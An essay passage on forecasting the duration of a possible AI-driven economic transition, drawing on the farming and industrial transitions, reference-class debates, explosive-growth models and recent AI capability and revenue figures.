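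| List | Turning points | Factor by which waits shrink | Next one due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meyer | 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100, 1750 | 2.4–2.5 | About 2010 |
| LePoire | 13,000 BCE, 3000 BCE, 500, 1550, 1850, 1960 | 2.7–3.5 | Late 1990s |
| Hanson | 600 million, 2 million, 10,000 and 200 years ago | 200–300 | About 1840 |
| Goth | *Homo sapiens*, farming, industry | 33 | About 70 years from now |

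Hanson bases his forecast on doublings of output instead of years. Meyer's and LePoire's lists have no dates in common, yet in both, the intervals between transitions shrink by a fairly steady factor. This is reason to suspect that the pattern comes partly from how people write such lists.

A common criticism is that recent events are better remembered. Suppose important events happened at a constant rate throughout history, and the chance that a list includes one is inversely proportional to its age. The expected number of listed events between *a* and *b* years ago is then

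k ln(b/a)

where k is a constant. The list would contain as many events from between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago as from between 150 and 50 years ago, because both spans cover a factor of three. History would seem to accelerate towards whatever year the list was written in.

LePoire's list closely resembles this, with dates rounded to 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago. Meyer's fits less well, since he included nothing from the two centuries before he wrote, and the intervals between his events shrink toward zero around 2190 instead of in his own time. LePoire also cites Jonathan Huebner's count of innovations per person, which peaked in the late nineteenth century. A count per person can fall while the total rises, but this peak is still hard to reconcile with a list whose events come ever faster.

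The best defence of choosing farming and industry is that the choice doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what was important. Growth eventually rose after each, and the definition used here excludes changes such as the rise of commercial markets unless growth rose too. The objection that turning points are chosen subjectively therefore gives little reason to doubt the durations of farming and industry. But I would give almost no weight to dates extrapolated from longer lists, so adding more turning points is not a good way to make up for having only two cases.

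### Accelerations that stalled

Historians name a transition after it has succeeded. LePoire points out that Han China used blast furnaces, that Song China used coke in metalworking, and that Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered device in the first century. None of these led to an industrial revolution. He compares industrialisation to a chain reaction, in which each invention makes others more likely. If inventions come too slowly, people forget one or take it for granted before the next arrives, and the reaction dies out.

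Leaving out accelerations that never became transitions can make transitions look quicker than they are. Suppose that war, plague or bad government has a 30% chance of ending an acceleration in any given century. An acceleration that needs one century to become a transition has a 70% chance of succeeding, while one that needs three centuries has a 34% chance. If both kinds start equally often, the completed cases will include about twice as many short ones as long ones.

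I think completed transitions are mostly the right evidence for how long a transition takes if it finishes. They are much less useful to someone who sees growth speeding up and wants to know whether a transition has begun. That person needs to know how often similar accelerations faded, which two successes can't show. Nobody has a full list of failures, partly because it is unclear what would count as one. For example, some peoples of north-western America lived in permanent villages, fed by abundant salmon, and never took up farming, but it would be odd to call that a stalled transition.

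### Industry grew out of farming

The simplest calculations also assume the past cases are independent, but Britain could industrialise only because farmers could feed people who did other work. LePoire describes each phase of history as an attempt to solve problems the previous one created. In his account, Europe spent more than a thousand years after the fall of Rome building up the trade, finance and machinery that industry needed.

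The random shocks in Roodman's model of world output have lasting effects for a similar reason. In his example, an epidemic or a change in climate could have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Developments that needed wheels would presumably have come later too.

Two past transitions provide less evidence about the typical duration if their durations are positively correlated. If the correlation is ρ, their average is as informative as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the transitions to farming and industry would count as about 1.3 independent cases. We can't estimate the correlation because we have only one pair of durations.

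The next transition will start with everything industry left behind, including electricity, universities and worldwide trade. This invalidates the argument that it has a one in three chance of being the shortest, which requires that the order of the three transitions makes no difference. It is also a fairly good reason to put the chance above one in three. But a modern economy has far more equipment, law and habit to replace than Britain had in 1760, so the inheritance could also slow the transition down. On balance I expect it to help, but how much is close to a guess.

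### What set the pace

Even independent cases would be a poor guide if something different limited the speed of each. The yearly harvest limited how quickly farmers could domesticate cereals. The number of farmers could grow only as fast as their families did, and in many regions farming spread as those families moved. Industrialisation depended much more on building mines, canals and factories. These took years to build, and owners had to pay for them out of what the economy already produced.

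This is a particular problem for Goth's formula, which reuses the ratio of the two durations. If plant breeding set the first duration and construction set the second, the ratio compares two unrelated processes and is no reason to expect the next transition to be another 25 times as fast.

Yudkowsky made a general version of this objection in the 2008 debate, using Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers design the chips, so the doubling time presumably depends partly on how fast people think. He accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, but objected to extending it past the point where machines that think a million times faster than people design the chips, because the conditions that produced the trend would no longer hold.

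Hanson answered that events with different causes can still be alike in ways that matter. Economists who study growth often group dissimilar inventions together, and he thought their concepts had proved useful across many cases. He also admits, in IEEE Spectrum, that nobody knows precisely how and why the Industrial Revolution arose. That makes it harder both to prove that the causes were different and to say why the pattern should continue.

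It seems more useful to ask which of the old limits would apply again. The yearly harvest would not limit a transition based on software, and migration would matter much less, since people can send a program anywhere in minutes. Building any power stations or factories it needed would still take time, and so would changing how people work together. These remaining limits are mostly the ones that slowed industrialisation, so its duration is a better guide than that of the spread of farming. I think this is the strongest objection to a formula that uses both durations.

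### Where outside views have been tested

The method's good reputation comes from experiments on much smaller questions. Yudkowsky describes two in his 2010 post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In the first, people who had to plan exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the second, Japanese students expected to complete an essay ten days before the deadline but completed it one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had also finished it one day before the deadline.

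The students would have made better forecasts by assuming their usual result than by thinking about the essay. Each had already done many similar tasks, and the new one was no more unusual than the rest. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. We have only two past transitions, thousands of years apart, so we know very little about what durations to expect.

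The experiments also corrected a known error, since people's plans were consistently too optimistic. No comparable record shows whether detailed forecasts of civilisational transitions tend to be too fast or too slow. But I think working out the details can make these forecasters, like the people in the experiments, more confident without making them more accurate. That is a reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but it does not make an average of two durations reliable.

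Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks people often use the reputation of these experiments to support methods that nobody tested. His *Taboo “Outside View”* lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appears on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He has the impression that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and he wants people to drop it and name their method instead.

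A critical reviewer replies under the post that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that asking what someone means would be enough. That seems right to me, but Kokotajlo's distinctions are useful here. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the cases can be few and the similarities weak. By that description, comparing AI with farming and industry is an analogy, while Goth's formula extends a trend. Another commenter says that calling Hanson's sequence of farming, industry and AI an outside view makes the reasoning sound stronger than it is. Either method can be worth using, but the students' essays are not evidence that either one works.

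### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no such cases exist for the arrival of AI. He thought people usually choose an analogy after deciding what they want it to show.

Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, and checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had invented this class with the question already in mind, and that choosing which predictions belonged in it would create another opportunity for bias. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead.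 The objection is fair, but it applies to any class assembled for the purpose, including one that supports Yudkowsky's own view.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had proposed choosing a forecasting method to suit the problem. He would calculate the answer when every part of the problem is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, and use the outside view when there are many cases with similar causes. For something with new causes, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions that the evidence strongly favours. He said that much faster minds would speed up technology, but would not say by how much.

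He then asked how Hanson would react if the next growth mode turned out to be too slow, too fast or not exponential. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. He had also written that the next transition would take "a few years at most". People who quote only that forecast leave out the large chance he gave that the pattern would not hold.

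The 2010 post gives the dispute its best-known label, "reference class tennis". One commenter on the forum had classed belief in a technological singularity with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson classed the singularity with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and conclude that cautious forecasts will look absurdly conservative. Each class supports the conclusion its proposer already favoured, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which past event it resembled.

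Hanson answered in the comments that he had never treated his projection as the end of the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson also said that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that the real question is how well tested the concepts behind a forecast are. He returned to the comparison in *Foom Debate, Again*. He argued there that an AI able to take over the world within days would amount to a sudden, lasting jump in economic growth, and so was worth comparing with other such jumps.

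Yudkowsky is right that two or three analogies are not enough to justify ignoring arguments about causes. But the weak inside view has no track record either, as he couldn't think of a past case in which it had conflicted with a simple extrapolation. Reasoning about causes can also start from the wrong causes. In 2008, Hanson listed hand-written programs and copies of human brains as routes to machine intelligence that he and Yudkowsky both considered feasible. Today's leading systems instead learn from large amounts of data.

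### Whether things end slowly

People who study threats to human survival sometimes make the same kind of inference about decline. Most empires took decades or centuries to fall. Neanderthals dwindled for more than 15,000 years. The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 250 million years ago, is estimated to have lasted between 200,000 and 15 million years. Someone might conclude from such cases that if humanity ever dies out, it will probably do so slowly.

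The class of fallen empires and extinctions has many more members than the class of civilisational transitions, but it has similar problems. The end of an empire is hard to date. Rome fell in 476, or in 1453 if the Byzantine Empire counts as its continuation. Fossils are too sparse to distinguish a species that vanished in fifty years from one that took five thousand. A mass extinction, the loss of most species, can also take a very long time even if each species disappears quickly.

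There is poor evidence that endings have been steadily speeding up. LePoire finds that states in Mesopotamia and Egypt became shorter-lived until about 600 BCE, after which major empires began to last longer. These are whole lifespans, not periods of decline, but they show that a trend in historical durations can reverse.

Past durations are a better guide to how long a state will take to collapse from familiar causes, such as invasion or a run of bad harvests, than to how long the next transition will take. There are dozens of such collapses, and their causes recur. These cases are much weaker evidence about human extinction, which has never happened, and about threats that didn't exist when the empires fell. No ancient army could destroy a city in seconds, as a nuclear weapon can, so the slow decline of Rome is little evidence of how long a nuclear war would take.

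## Weighing the prior against evidence about AI

A forecaster can treat a 20% prior for a transition of under ten years, based on the record of past transitions, as a first estimate and adjust it for what we know about AI. The forecaster can also use the prior as a burden of proof, to judge how strong the case for such a transition must be before we should believe it. This second use needs less precision, because it only has to separate claims that need good evidence from claims that need extraordinary evidence.

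### How exceptional this century would have to be

The heaviest burden of proof comes from a debate about a broader claim, the philosopher Derek Parfit's statement that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) takes this to mean that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence as the amount of good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly. The question matters in practice because money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so people who want to help the distant future should spend now only if today's opportunities are exceptional.

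MacAskill sets his prior by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the *m* most influential of *n* people is then *m*/*n*. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are in the top million as if we are not. By his figures, a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more.

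He also calls the conclusion "fishy". If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, he thinks that if we conclude that we live at the most important moment in history, we have probably made a mistake in our reasoning.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this argument depends mostly on the prior, and that MacAskill chose the wrong one. Extinction can happen only once, and so can the permanent lock-in of one set of values. An early occurrence rules out a later one, so the probability should fall over time instead of being spread evenly over the whole future. Under a rule like Laplace's, an event that hasn't happened in 2,000 centuries has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in the next one. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now,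 which raises the chance to about 5%. Getting from 5% to 10% takes evidence that is only about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with MacAskill's factor of 10 million.

MacAskill objected that Ord's figure depends on when the count starts. He also pointed out that, under the same rule, the first human would have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones or where the future population is radically uncertain. This is a good answer for extinction, but it makes the rule hard to apply to transitions, since farming did not prevent industry.

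MacAskill's prior does not apply to transitions either. If several more changes as large as industrialisation lie ahead, this century could contain one without being the most important in history. Someone who expects a fast transition therefore does not need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 100 million to one.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, a published reply, Mogensen (2023) finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticises both his argument from priors and a second argument, that influence has been rising and should go on rising. MacAskill has since moved towards the hinge of history view he had criticised. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. His interview with 80,000 Hours includes a section on how he was "wrong(ish)" about both AI timelines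 and the hinge of history.

### Karnofsky's lighter burden

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, though he says he first found such claims too wild. If civilisation could last billions of years, a random century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. But he thinks a civilisation that eventually spreads across the galaxy will probably begin to do so within the next 100,000 years. That gives each of the next thousand centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive.

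He accepts that this is still about a hundred times too low for his purposes. To close the gap, he points out that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and that serious work on AI is less than a century old. These facts do make our period special, but MacAskill replies that they apply about equally to the next few centuries, so they narrow down the period without picking out this century.

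Karnofsky's claims about AI itself need much less support. In 2021 he estimated a roughly two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological research would arrive by 2100. Davidson's semi-informative prior for AGI by 2100 is 20%. Moving from 20% to two thirds requires evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is strong evidence for an informal argument to provide, but it is far from extraordinary.

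A common objection is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while automated research might imply growth of 100% or more. Karnofsky replies that growth looks much less steady over thousands of years. In the Cold Takes note on economic history, he says his arguments would be "some amount weaker" if that history turned out to consist of separate growth modes with little acceleration within them. He thinks they would survive, because growth would still have changed enormously at least twice. His theoretical reasons for expecting AI to raise growth would not change.

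That is right about whether growth could rise sharply again, but the choice between growth modes and a smooth curve matters much more for how long the change would take.

### How far evidence moves a prior

Bayes' rule says how much a prior should change. In its simplest form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 20% prior for a transition of under ten years is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 turns this into 10 to 4, or 71%. A 2% prior is odds of 1 to 49, and the same evidence makes it 10 to 49, or 17%.

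| Prior for a transition of under ten years | After evidence 10 times likelier if true | After evidence 100 times likelier if true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

Both priors are defensible, because the lengths of the two past transitions support roughly either figure, depending on how historians date them. If the evidence favoured a fast transition by a factor of 10, one forecaster would bet on a fast transition and the other against it. If the factor were 100, both would bet on it, though one would put the chance of being wrong about eight times as high as the other would.

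The prior therefore matters most when the evidence is weak. It also matters when the evidence is striking but doesn't distinguish a short transition from a long one. For example, we would expect AI systems to improve very quickly at the start of either a five-year or a thirty-year transition. If they improve that quickly this year, the Bayes factor for a short duration could be close to 1, even if the same evidence makes it far more likely that a transition is about to begin.

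Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. If three independent signs are each five times more likely under a fast transition than a slow one, together they multiply the odds of a fast transition by 125. If all three are test scores that rose because the same few models improved, they could multiply the odds by little more than 5.

### Models in which AI makes growth explode

A forecaster could also set history aside and model how AI would raise growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review three arguments that AI could make growth explosive. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

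The first argument is about feedback. In a standard model of research,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where A is the level of technology and I is the effort that goes into research. A higher φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI can replace workers, an economy can invest its output in more workers as well as more machines. Growth then accelerates if

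λ/φ + β > 1

where β measures how output responds when workers and machines increase together. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, which means that doubling research effort eventually yields about a third of a doubling in technology. Growth accelerates if β is above 0.68, or in other words if doubling all workers and machines raises output by more than about 60%. That is a fairly undemanding condition.

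The same equation gives a stricter condition for feedback within research alone. Suppose better AI adds to research effort in proportion to A, with no extra investment from the rest of the economy. Growth in A then speeds up only if λ/φ is above 1. At 0.32, each improvement produces a smaller one and the acceleration fades. The ratio for AI research could be quite different from this economy-wide figure, so a self-sustaining acceleration is still possible. But AI could also do all of a laboratory's research without the pace continuing to rise.

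Their second argument doesn't depend on new technology. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers and the capital they use. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely until computing becomes cheaper.

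The third argument allows for some tasks that AI cannot do. With plausible assumptions about how far one task can substitute for another, automating 90% of tasks would eventually raise output 100-fold. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. If firms took fifty years to automate those tasks, growth would average less than 10% a year and might never become explosive. In this argument, growth depends partly on how long the transition takes, so we cannot use the model to estimate that duration.

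Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for using AI would be so large. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. This suggests that bans fail to stop a technology from spreading, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to delay it.

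They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and caution against high confidence in that figure. Their models mostly concern growth after AI can do most work. No economy has had such AI, so the models are as untested as a prior based on two transitions, though the models' assumptions are easier to inspect.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

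In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs in American data that the economy was already heading towards growth above 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. His central question is whether computing can replace other inputs. If it can do so easily enough, growth keeps rising, but if production always needs a certain amount of labour and materials, better computers eventually make little difference.

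| What Nordhaus expected before a singularity | Result | Projected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | None |
| Computing and software become a larger share of capital | Positive | Over a century away |
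| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | Negative | None |

The distant dates depend heavily on how easily capital replaces labour. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25 (above 1, capital can replace labour fairly easily). Nordhaus expects growth to pass 20% when capital receives about 80% of income, up from the roughly 40% implied by his projection. With an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must rise nearly 8,000-fold to reach that share, which takes about 94 years at 10% a year. With an elasticity of 2, it must rise only 36-fold, which takes 38 years. Extra investment would shorten both periods.

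Nordhaus estimated substitution using data from decades when computers could do only some of what people do. He points out that replacing human intelligence would be different from earlier automation. If an airline needs one pilot per flight instead of two, each pilot's output doubles, but if it needs none, the number of pilots no longer limits output. His tests could therefore stay negative until shortly before AI could do whole jobs.

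Investment has changed most since Nordhaus wrote. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Nordhaus found that computers were a falling share of capital, and he based his projection for computing and software on growth between 1960 and 2012, so that projection may now be too slow. But American growth is still far below 20%, and companies can invest heavily in a technology that disappoints them. The spending is better evidence that firms expect a transition to start than that one has started.

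### What AI systems can do

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

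The January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, though METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). At four months per doubling, 16 hours would grow to 160 hours, about a month of work, in just over a year.

This trend is strong evidence about when a transition could start, because a system that completes month-long projects could take over much more work than one that completes tasks lasting a few minutes. It is weak evidence about how long the transition would take, because a model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software tasks may still be of little use in a hospital, and the trend does not measure how long hospitals take to change.

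The laboratories' own figures bear more directly on duration, since AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the rest of the transition. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the figures rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share rose sharply, but even if Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

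OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that choosing what to test and judging the answer may be harder to automate than running experiments. If so, those steps will limit how much AI can speed up research.

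### Signs in productivity and output

AI has raised coding activity far more than releases of finished software, which is some evidence against a short transition. This gap is only weak evidence of how fast the economy will grow once firms have reorganised around AI.

AI companies' revenue roughly indicates AI's share of the economy. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). OpenAI's annual rate was more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Together that is about a thousandth of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, but some of it replaces spending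 on older products.

If that share tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of world output in just over four years. OpenAI's revenue slightly more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Such revenue growth is among the better evidence for a short transition because it measures what customers will pay for. But as Hanson warned, growth this fast almost always slows once an activity becomes large.

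### The spread of forecasts

Informed people still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

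Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel had to predict when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated AI researcher needs to be good at only one. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel gave, but test scores have improved faster than practical usefulness before.

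All these dates are for when a technology arrives, so they help estimate when a transition starts but not how long it would take.

### Kokotajlo's case against using GDP

Kokotajlo thinks growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this point could come well before world output accelerates, because growth results from better AI and follows it with a delay. He compares predicting AI from output with predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

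His scenarios depend on some abilities mattering politically before they matter economically. Transforming the economy requires AI that is cheap enough to replace millions of workers, along with new factories and products. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could be far too expensive to transform the economy and still help a faction take power. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that output did not rise at all. In another of his scenarios, slow adoption hides rapid progress until annual growth jumps directly from 3% to 300%.

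Kokotajlo offers European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter replied that the change was visible in national figures. In the commenter's data, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output.

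Growth is still a reasonable way to date the transitions to farming and industry, since a transition as defined here includes a lasting rise in growth, but his argument affects how we would time the next one. As with English industrialisation, measuring by output would give a later start than measuring by changes in work. If AI changes research and politics for ten years before growth responds, and growth then rises within three years, an economist could reasonably call it a three-year transition. People living through it would have had thirteen years of change, and some of the most important decisions might have come in the first ten.
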